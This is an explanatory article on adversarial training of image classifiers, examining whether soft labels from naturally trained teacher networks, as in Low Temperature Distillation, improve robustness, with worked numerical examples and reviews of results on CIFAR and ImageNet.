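# Soft labels from naturally trained teachers in adversarial training

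## What is adversarial training, and what does a soft label change in it?

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs. A neural network can classify photographs almost perfectly and still fail on the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. An algorithm generates these examples against the model during training, and the model learns to classify them correctly.

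Every training image also needs a label, usually a one-hot label, which gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to all others. A soft label spreads probability over several classes and can come from the outputs of a second network, called the teacher. The model being trained is then called the student, whether or not it is smaller than the teacher. A natural teacher has been trained only on clean images. It classifies these accurately but has almost no robustness, so it is not obvious that a robust student could gain anything from it.

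A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give two conditions for a successful perturbation $\delta$ of an image $x$: the model's most probable class for $x+\delta$ is incorrect, and the size of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The usual measure of size is the largest change to any single number (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and the usual limit for small images is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range.

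Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A perturbation of zero is allowed, so an image that the model misclassifies without any change also counts as a robust failure. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed natural accuracy, which is the accuracy on unmodified test images.

Three datasets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes, so each class has only 500. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual perturbation limit is 4/255.

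### The training objective

For each class, a classifier computes a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_k$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training needs a measure of how far these probabilities lie from the label $y$. The standard choice is cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,p) = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

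With a one-hot label, cross-entropy reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the label $y$ and the prediction $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,p)=\sum_i y_i \log (y_i/p_i)$, is zero only when the two distributions agree. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the label, which measures how spread out the label is. That entropy does not depend on the model, so a change to the model that lowers cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

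Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy on clean images. Adversarial training minimises it on the worst image within the limit. Writing $f_\theta(x)$ for the probabilities of a network with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation plays the attacker and the outer minimisation plays the defender. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

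$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1})\big)\Big)$$

PGD begins from a random perturbation within the limit. At each step it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the image's numbers, keeps only the sign of that response, and shifts every number by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then moves any number more than 8/255 from its original value back to that limit. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255. Starting from its original value, a number reaches the limit after four steps in one direction, and can then only stay there or move back. PGD runs again for every batch of images because the network has changed since the last one, and according to Bartoldson and colleagues, one training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

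TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the objective in two. In the notation of Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, its loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f_\theta(x)\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term in the TRADES loss is ordinary training on the clean image. The second is a self-alignment term, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean image and on its adversarial version. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and *LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) cites earlier work that puts it at about 6. The label $y$ appears only in the first term, but it affects the adversarial output indirectly, because the self-alignment term ties that output to the clean one. Changing the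 label in TRADES therefore changes the target for both outputs.

### Measuring robustness

A published robust accuracy is the share of test images on which a particular attack failed. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might have succeeded on more of the images.

PGD alone gives a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. It follows gradients, and some networks have adversarial examples that their gradients don't help find, a fault known as gradient masking. The usual standard is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Three of them follow gradients, with different losses or update rules. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model's outputs, so Chen and Lee rely on it to expose gradient masking.

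*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies more than three points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack for the same networks. After standard adversarial training, a ResNet-18, a small standard network, scored 49.11% under PGD and 45.83% under AutoAttack. With TRADES the figures were 52.66% and 49.23%. The choice of PGD hyperparameters can also change how methods rank. Of the two sets Zi and colleagues used, one put TRADES ahead of ARD, a method that trains a small network on the outputs of a larger robust one, and the other put ARD ahead. Under AutoAttack the two methods were 0.04 points apart. Bartoldson and colleagues, who used 40 PGD steps and a different loss, found accuracies only about one point above AutoAttack's, so no fixed correction converts one kind of figure into the other.

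AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, reports that AutoAttack gave lower robustness estimates than the original publications for almost all defences, but the organisers still invite attacks designed against particular models. One network that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack fell to 7.40% under a heavier attack.

The highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, with a natural accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached it in 2024 with a very large network and 300 million synthetic training images. MeanSparse, a later modification of that network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. The best CIFAR-10 model in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reaches 72.03%. *Sensitivity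 as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports further gains from adding a distance-based classifier to existing robust models, but this addition obstructs gradient attacks, so Wang had to devise a separate attack to test it.

On CIFAR-100 the top entry on RobustBench is at 42.66%. On ImageNet at 4/255, Huang and colleagues report 56.42%. Typical models are well below these levels. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the models on the leaderboard and compared their natural accuracy with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture:

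| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean natural accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Natural accuracy lost against a matched ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The last column is one reason to take an interest in natural teachers, which still have the accuracy that robust networks have given up.

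Many experiments on soft labels use modest networks and no extra data, so their results should be compared with those from similar setups. On WideResNet-34-10, a mid-sized network common in this literature, RobustBench lists 44.04% for an early model with standard adversarial training and 53.08% for TRADES. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training, 0.46 points above the strongest earlier fast method. At this level a gain of two points is respectable, though far smaller than what larger networks and synthetic data can bring.

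Robust accuracy may also have a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that it will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. People did about as well in their small human study, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fit.

### Soft labels and temperature

A teacher's softmax output can serve as a soft label as it stands, but a confident teacher's output is hard to tell from a one-hot label. Researchers therefore often divide the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

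$$p_i^{T}=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a teacher gives a picture of a cat the logits (10, 5, 0).

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck | Entropy (at most 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.06 |

Temperature never changes the order of the classes by probability. At temperature 1, the label is one-hot for most purposes. At 5, the cat is still clearly the most probable class, but the label also shows that the picture is more like a dog than a truck. At 15, the label is close to uniform, and even the truck has almost a quarter of the probability. A temperature below 1 sharpens the label towards one-hot.

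A soft label changes the gradient used to train the student. For a student that uses the ordinary softmax, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the label's. Suppose the student outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for cat, dog and truck. Against the one-hot label (1, 0, 0), the differences are −0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. Gradient descent moves against them, so the cat logit rises and the other two fall. The gradient shrinks as the cat probability approaches 1 but never reaches zero, since a softmax cannot output exactly 1. Against the label from temperature 5, the differences are 0.23, −0.17 and −0.06, so the cat logit falls and the dog logit rises faster than the truck logit. This gradient reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the label's.

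A soft label limits how confident the student should become and ranks the wrong classes. Label smoothing, an older technique, only limits confidence, because it takes a little probability from the true class and shares it among the others without regard to the image. Even the record model on the leaderboard, from Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with label smoothing of 0.1 rather than pure one-hot labels.

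### Natural and robust teachers

The practice of training one network on another's outputs is called knowledge distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed it in 2015 as a way to fit the abilities of a large network into a small one. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, describe the usual loss, a weighted sum of two parts. For a student $S$ and a teacher $T$ at temperature $\tau$ it is

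$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

The first part fits the model to the true label, and the second fits it to the teacher's output. Dividing the logits by $\tau$ shrinks the gradients, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates. Both parts use only clean images, so training involves no attack.

Under these conditions, a natural teacher passes on its accuracy but no robustness. Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it scored 94.75% on clean test images and 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. A student with the same architecture, distilled from it at temperature 30, scored 94.92% and 0.0%. Defensive distillation, an earlier and similar method, had seemed to make networks robust, but only because of gradient masking.

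A robust teacher, meaning an adversarially trained one, can instead pass on robustness to a student that never trains on adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 teacher with 76.54% natural and 44.46% robust accuracy produced a student with 76.13% natural and 40.13% robust accuracy. This does not work with every robust teacher. A larger one with 45.75% robust accuracy produced a small MobileNetV2 student with only 5.46% robust accuracy.

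Robust teachers are also usually less confident than natural ones. Salvatore and colleagues put the confidence of robust networks on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at 60–70%, and that of standard networks often at 95% or more. A natural teacher's labels therefore usually need a higher temperature before they differ much from one-hot labels, whereas a robust teacher's are already soft.

A teacher with 0% robust accuracy cannot make a student robust through plain distillation, because the student has no other source of robustness. Adversarial training supplies one. The attack targets the student, and the loss penalises the student for wrong outputs anywhere within the limit, wherever the label came from. If the teacher computes its label from the clean image, it never has to classify an adversarial one, and a natural teacher is right on about 95% of clean images, far more often than the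 robust ResNet-18 above. On this reasoning, a teacher need not be robust if its probabilities on clean images are good. Chen and Lee built their method on that idea and report gains in robust accuracy. Zi and colleagues, however, hold that only a robust network's probabilities can convey how a robust network behaves, and they report that soft labels from natural teachers failed to improve robustness.

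## Why might one-hot labels hold back robust models?

There are two separate arguments that one-hot labels harm adversarial training. The ambiguity argument is that some clean images resemble several classes, and a one-hot label doesn't show this. The label-noise argument is that the attack can change what an image looks like while the image keeps its old label. In both arguments, a label is better the closer it is to the true class probabilities, which one can picture as the shares of careful annotators who would choose each class for that exact image.

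### Ambiguous images

Chen and Lee argue that one-hot labels train a network to be certain even when the correct label is ambiguous. Their examples are handwritten digits that could be either of two numbers, ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, and ImageNet classes that nearly coincide, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In TRADES, the self-alignment term passes this bias toward certainty to the adversarial output.

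To measure the damage, Chen and Lee define the discrepancy of a model $Z$:

$$G(Z)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} y^g_i(x)\,\log\frac{y^g_i(x)}{p_i(x)}\Big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, $p_i(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to class $i$, and $y^g_i(x)$ is the true probability of that class. The discrepancy is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's output, averaged over images. Training on one-hot labels minimises the same expression with the one-hot label in place of $y^g$, so its target is wrong wherever the true distribution is not one-hot.

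This measure heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. Suppose an image has true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes. The discrepancy is 0.14 for an output of (0.99, 0.01), 1.06 for (0.999999, 0.000001), and infinite for an exactly one-hot output. Slightly softening a near-certain output therefore risks little and can avoid a large discrepancy. Chen and Lee calculate that moving from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.99, 0.01) lowers the discrepancy as soon as the true probability of the less likely class exceeds 0.004. Further softening is harder to justify, since moving from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.75, 0.25) helps only if that probability is above about 0.22.

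Chen and Lee then simulated a two-class dataset in which 3% of the images are ambiguous, with true probabilities $(1-\gamma,\gamma)$. The other 97% are clear, with true probabilities $(1-e,e)$, where $e$ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithms finite. One simulated model outputs $(1-e,e)$ for every image, as if it had learned one-hot labels perfectly. The other, a soft model, outputs $(1-s,s)$ for every image, with $s=\gamma/10$. The soft model is slightly wrong about all the clear images, but they found that it always had the lower discrepancy. In a version with more classes, a soft model had the lower discrepancy even though it misclassified 1% of the images.

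The size of the soft model's advantage depends on how close to certainty the one-hot model gets. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $e$ at one in a million, the discrepancy is 0.032 for the one-hot model and 0.014 for the soft one. With $e$ at one in a thousand, both are about 0.011, so the advantage nearly disappears. Robust networks are much less certain than either setting assumes. The simulation also includes no images, trained networks or attack. It shows that a few ambiguous images can dominate an average divergence, but not that softer labels make a student more robust.

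### Evidence from human labels

Human judgements allow a better test. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 of them, about 51 for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives for each image the share of people who chose each class.

Most of the images are fairly clear. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) scored each image as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other class. A score of 0 means everyone chose the official label, and a score of 1 means another class was just as popular. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, and about 2% scored above 0.7.

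Ambiguous images cause more than their share of errors, but there are too few of them to explain much. The images that leading robust models misclassified had an average ambiguity score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. When Zhang and Evans let one robust model abstain on the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the model had failed on every one of those images, abstaining would have raised its accuracy only to 60.7%. It still failed on almost 40% of the remaining images, most of which people find easy. If ambiguity lowers robust accuracy by more than about a point, it must do so through training, by distorting what the network learns about clear images too.

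Peterson and colleagues did train on the human labels, though without adversarial training. They started with networks of eight architectures trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, then trained them further on CIFAR-10H images with either one-hot or human labels. They attacked the resulting networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

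| Architecture | Accuracy under FGSM, one-hot labels | Accuracy under FGSM, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 7% | 8% |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% |
| ResNext | 25% | 24% |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% |
| ResNet preact | 17% | 29% |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% |

Human labels helped five architectures, two of them by more than ten points, and slightly hurt two others. Under PGD, however, accuracy fell to 0% with one-hot labels and 1% with human labels. The loss rose more slowly under PGD after training on human labels, but that is weak evidence of robustness, because a less confident network has a smaller loss when it is wrong.

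So labels closer to the truth do not by themselves make a network robust. The experiments of Peterson and colleagues do not show whether such labels would add robustness to adversarial training. CIFAR-10H is also an awkward dataset for testing this, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and CIFAR-10H has only a fifth as many images as the usual training set.

### Labels that the attack makes wrong

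Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training introduces label noise even if every clean label is perfect, because an adversarial example inherits its label from the clean image. If the attack makes a horse look a little like a deer, the true class probabilities change, but the label still assigns all the probability to "horse".

Write $x$ for the clean image, $x'$ for its adversarial version, and $P(Y|x)$ and $P(Y'|x')$ for their true class probabilities. Dong and colleagues assume that each clean label is a fair draw from $P(Y|x)$, so an ambiguous clean image does not count as an error. They define the label noise $p_e(\mathcal{D}')$ as the share of examples in the adversarial training set $\mathcal{D}'$ whose label differs from the true one, where the true label is a draw from $P(Y'|x')$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

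$$p_e(\mathcal{D}')\ge\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,(1-q(\mathcal{D}))}{2L}-\frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The symbols on the right are as follows:

- $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit.
- $q(\mathcal{D})$ is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned class over the clean images. It equals 1 if no clean image is ambiguous.
- $L$ is the fastest rate at which the true probability of the assigned class can change as the image changes.
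- $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the limit (the extreme eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives).
- $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails because of an unlucky sample. For 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is only about 0.006.

The proof compares distributions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance between the distributions of assigned and true labels can't exceed the share of cases where the labels differ, so it is a lower bound on the label noise, apart from the sampling error in the last term.

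The proof next bounds how far the attack moves the true distribution. It assumes the attacker steps in the direction that lowers the true probability of the assigned class fastest. That probability drops by at least $\varepsilon$ times its slope, minus a correction for curvature, and the distance the distribution moves is at least half that drop.

The remaining step is to bound the slope. The slope is zero at a peak, where the probability of the assigned class is 1 and can't rise further. An image with a probability of 0.8, for example, must be at least $(1-0.8)/L$ from the nearest peak, because the probability changes at a rate of at most $L$. The slope grows with distance from the peak at a rate of at least $\sigma_m$, so it is at least $(1-0.8)\,\sigma_m/L$ at that image. Averaging over images replaces the 0.8 with $q(\mathcal{D})$.

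The bound therefore rises with the perturbation limit, because a larger perturbation can change the class probabilities more. It falls as data quality improves, because the probabilities barely change around images whose class is nearly certain. Ambiguity is linked to label noise because an attack can easily shift an ambiguous image's class probabilities.

The bound has limited practical use. Nobody can measure $L$, $\sigma_m$ or $\sigma_M$ for the true probabilities of photographs, so the bound can't be used to calculate a noise percentage for CIFAR-10. At large $\varepsilon$ the squared term dominates and the bound weakens, although the noise itself does not necessarily fall. For an attack that uses a real network's gradients, Dong and colleagues have to subtract further terms from the bound to account for the network's errors.

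In their worked example, an attack perturbs many copies of one image that is certainly a cat. It lowers the true probability of "cat" to 0.9 on every copy and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes, but the label still gives "cat" probability 1. The total variation distance between the label and the true distribution is half the sum of 0.1 (for "cat") and 0.1 (for the other nine classes together), which is 0.1. Because this small shift affects every copy, at least about 10% of the labels are wrong, equivalent to some 5,000 mislabelled images in a training set the size of CIFAR-10's. Yet "cat" is still by far the best single label for every copy, so anyone who inspected the dataset would find nothing to correct.

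Real attacks shift what people see in at least some images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture of a horse that people no longer labelled "horse" after AutoAttack altered it, and their human study, mentioned earlier, put the share of such images at roughly a tenth. They also cite earlier findings that attacks on robust networks fool people more readily than attacks on ordinary ones. Adversarial training makes the attacked network more robust, so the shift may well grow as training goes on.

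### Robust overfitting

The main evidence for label noise comes from robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.35% at its best point and 41.42% at the end of training. Natural accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91% over the same period.

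One-hot labels may hold back robust models because some of them are wrong. A network tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise the exceptions later, and memorising wrong labels makes it less accurate on new images. In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again if training continues long enough, a pattern known as double descent. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarial training, where the robust test error of a fairly large network began to fall again after 1,000 passes through the data. A medium-sized network overfitted and its error did not fall again, while the error of a small network fell throughout.

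Four further experiments test the explanation more directly, each with a random or selected subset of CIFAR-10 to save computation.

In one experiment, Dong and colleagues used a robust network to attack 5,000 training images once, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set without further attacks. It overfitted clearly when the perturbations were large, for example 16/255, and not at all on the unperturbed images. Perturbed images with their original labels can therefore cause overfitting even when the attacks don't change during training.

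Another experiment replaced the attack with Gaussian noise, which changes an image at random and rarely makes it look like another class. Even at a noise level of 80/255, where test error was about as high as on the attacked images, the network did not overfit. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports the same for Gaussian noise and for random pixels, so damage to the image alone is unlikely to cause the overfitting.

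The remaining two experiments vary the quantities in the bound. Robust overfitting faded as the perturbation limit shrank, and it also faded at a limit of 8/255 when training used only high-quality images. The data-quality test is less convincing. Dong and colleagues ranked images by the average probability that ten robust networks gave to the correct class, so their high-quality images are also the easy ones. A network might overfit less on easy images for reasons unrelated to label noise.

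They also tried replacing the labels for the adversarial images with soft labels from a robust teacher, using validation data to choose the temperature and the mixing weight for the true label. The table gives a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | One-hot labels, best | One-hot labels, end of training | Robust soft labels, best | Robust soft labels, end of training |
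|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

Overfitting almost disappeared, as expected if label noise causes it. Peak robust accuracy improved much less, by between one and two points. On this evidence, label noise explains why robust accuracy falls late in training better than it explains why robust accuracy is low to begin with.

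*NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reduced robust overfitting by deliberately flipping a share of the training labels to random classes, which seems to contradict the argument so far. The more labels it flipped, up to 30%, the better the robust accuracy at the end of training. This probably worked because it drew new flips throughout training, so the network never saw the same errors for long enough to memorise them. Cross-entropy is also linear in the label, so training on random flips is, on average, the same as training on a soft label. Flipping 10% of the labels to other classes gives the true class an average probability of 0.9 and spreads 0.1 evenly over the rest, which is exactly the correct label in the cat example above. Constantly changing label noise can therefore cancel some of the fixed noise that the attack introduces.

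The effect of the flipped labels depends on whether they are used in the attack or in training. When Zhang and colleagues used them in the attack but trained on the correct labels, natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. The attack was pushing images away from a class they did not belong to, which left the images much like clean ones.

### What a natural teacher can repair

If a natural teacher predicted the true class probabilities of every clean image, its labels would remove all the error due to ambiguity. Real natural teachers fall short of this, partly because they have usually memorised the images they label. After ordinary training, a network assigns very high confidence to almost every training image, whether or not the image is ambiguous, which is why Dong and colleagues avoided ordinary networks when they scored data quality.

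Naturally trained networks also disagree with people about which images are uncertain and which other classes they might belong to. Peterson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy between human labels and network outputs on held-out images. A DenseNet trained on one-hot labels scored 0.61, and further training on human labels reduced this to 0.32. The averaged predictions of eight one-hot-trained networks scored 0.41, closer to the human labels than any of the eight alone but not as close as the DenseNet trained on human labels. Part of the disagreement may be overconfidence, which a higher temperature can reduce, but changing the temperature cannot correct a teacher that ranks the incorrect classes in the wrong order.

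Even a perfect natural teacher, if given only the clean image, would not correct for the shift caused by the attack. In the cat example, the clean image is certainly a cat, so the teacher would return the one-hot label and the 10% noise would remain. Raising the temperature might happen to help, since a label with 0.95 on "cat" and the rest spread evenly is only 0.05 from the truth, half the original distance. But label smoothing gives the same label without a teacher. A gain from softened natural labels therefore doesn't prove that the teacher's knowledge of ambiguous images was responsible, and a fair test needs label smoothing of similar strength as a control.

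The student sees the adversarial image, so its soft label should give the class probabilities of that image. Querying the teacher on the adversarial image is meant to provide these, but the teacher has almost no robustness. Although the attack is built against the student, Chen and Lee note that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another with a similar architecture. If the teacher's probability for "cat" drops to 0.3 on an image that any person would still call a cat, its soft label is further from the true class probabilities than the one-hot label it replaced.

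## How does low-temperature distillation use a natural teacher, and what does it gain?

Chen and Lee built Low Temperature Distillation (LTD) on their ambiguity argument. LTD keeps most of TRADES but replaces the one-hot label in the clean term with the softened output of a natural teacher, which it queries only on clean images. Under AutoAttack, LTD students score 0.7 to 3.9 points higher than the published one-hot models Chen and Lee compare them with. Part of that gain probably comes from other differences in training.

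### The procedure

LTD first trains a teacher network on clean images with one-hot labels. The teacher has the same architecture as the student, so the method doesn't compress the model. The teachers in Chen and Lee's experiments have a natural accuracy of at least 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100.

The student then minimises the following loss for each clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$:

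$$\mathrm{CE}\big(g^{\tau}(x),f_\theta(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

Here $g^{\tau}(x)$ is the teacher's output at temperature $\tau$, and $f_\theta$ is the student's output at its own fixed temperature. Only the label in the first part is new, since the second part is the self-alignment term from TRADES, with its weight $\lambda$ again about 6.

At each training step, PGD attacks the current student using the original one-hot label, with eight attack steps on the CIFAR datasets and six on ImageNet. The teacher labels the clean images, and gradient descent lowers the sum of the two terms. The teacher's labels don't depend on the student, so they can also be computed before training starts. However, the training code crops and flips each image at random, and a label for the whole image may not suit a crop of it. Computing the labels during training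 avoids this problem. Either way, the teacher adds little computation, since the attack already needs several passes through the student for every image.

The attack uses the true label, but the student's loss does not include it, so if the teacher gets a training image wrong, the student learns the mistake. This should rarely happen with a natural teacher, because it has usually memorised its training images.

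Chen and Lee propose choosing the teacher's temperature in two steps. They first train networks on clean images alone, with soft labels at various temperatures, and rule out any temperature at which natural accuracy falls below a threshold. From the remaining temperatures, they choose the one that gives the lowest LTD loss. The second step is flawed if the loss uses cross-entropy, as written above, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the label, which rises with temperature. The search therefore favours low temperatures whether or not they make the student more robust. For CIFAR-10, they chose a temperature of 5, which also gave the best AutoAttack score.

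### One update in numbers

Take again the picture of a cat to which a teacher gives the logits (10, 5, 0) for cat, dog and truck. At temperature 5 its soft label is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Suppose the student outputs (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) on the clean image. The two labels then give these gradients of the clean term with respect to the logits:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's output on the clean image | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
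| Gradient with the one-hot label | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient with the teacher's label | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

With the one-hot label, the update raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. The student's prediction is already close to the teacher's label, so training on that label only slightly lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit.

The same numbers are a reason to keep the original one-hot label for the attack. PGD moves up the loss gradient, so with that label it lowers the cat logit and raises the others. With the teacher's label, it would start by raising the cat logit and lowering the dog logit, which makes the image look more like a cat to the student. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so it would take full-sized steps in this useless direction even though the gradient is tiny.

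Now suppose the attack changes the student's output to (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), so that it predicts "dog". The KL divergence between the clean and adversarial outputs is 0.19, so with a weight of 6 the penalty is 1.13. The penalty's gradient with respect to the adversarial image's logits is (−1.80, 1.50, 0.30), which pushes the adversarial output back towards "cat". Its gradient with respect to the clean image's logits is (1.56, −1.20, −0.36), which also pulls the clean output towards the adversarial one and makes it less certain.

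The self-alignment term dominates this single update, and the choice of label makes little difference. The label has more effect on where training can converge. With the teacher's label, both parts of the loss reach their minimum when the student outputs (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) on both the clean and adversarial images. With the one-hot label, they do so only if the student gives the labelled class a probability of 1 on both images. A robust network seldom gets near that, so the clean term keeps pushing the student's confidence up while the self-alignment term works against it. A soft label may help simply because the student can match it on both images, which would be true of any label with a suitable level of confidence, including one from label smoothing.

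### Why the student's temperature stays fixed

In ordinary knowledge distillation, the student's logits are also divided by the temperature during training, but not afterwards. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used this change of temperature in a defence called defensive distillation. They trained one network at a high temperature, trained a second at the same temperature using the first one's outputs as soft labels, and then ran the second at temperature 1. They didn't train either network on adversarial examples. The second network resisted the gradient attacks of the time, but only because the defence masked its gradients.

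Chen and Lee trace the masking to two causes that reinforce each other. The first is the form of the gradient that an attacker uses. For an image of true class $t$, it is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_t-1)\,\nabla_x z_t+\sum_{i\ne t}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. When $p_t$ is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, and so is the whole expression.

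The second cause is the change of temperature, which drives $p_t$ to 1. Suppose the student learns to output (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) at temperature 50. Since the softmax divides the logits by 50, the cat logit has to exceed the dog logit by 50 times $\ln(0.90/0.07)$, or about 128. At temperature 1, the softmax uses the full gap, and the probability of "dog" is below $10^{-55}$. The 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning rounds this to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

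Changing the temperature doesn't remove any adversarial examples. It doesn't affect which class scores highest, so the network misclassifies the same images at temperature 1 as at temperature 50. An attacker who knows about the defence can divide the logits by 50 again and recover a useful gradient.

Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with an attack that finds a small perturbation that raises the logit of a wrong class above that of the true class. The gradient of the difference between two logits, $\nabla_x z_t-\nabla_x z_i$, contains no probabilities, so it doesn't vanish when the softmax output is nearly one-hot.

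LTD softens only the teacher's output. In the revised version of their paper, Chen and Lee state that the student uses the same temperature in training and at test time, so its logits are not scaled up after training. If that temperature is 1, a student that matches the label (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) needs a gap of only about 1 between the cat and dog logits. The factor $p_t-1$ is then −0.33, which leaves plenty of gradient for an attacker to use.

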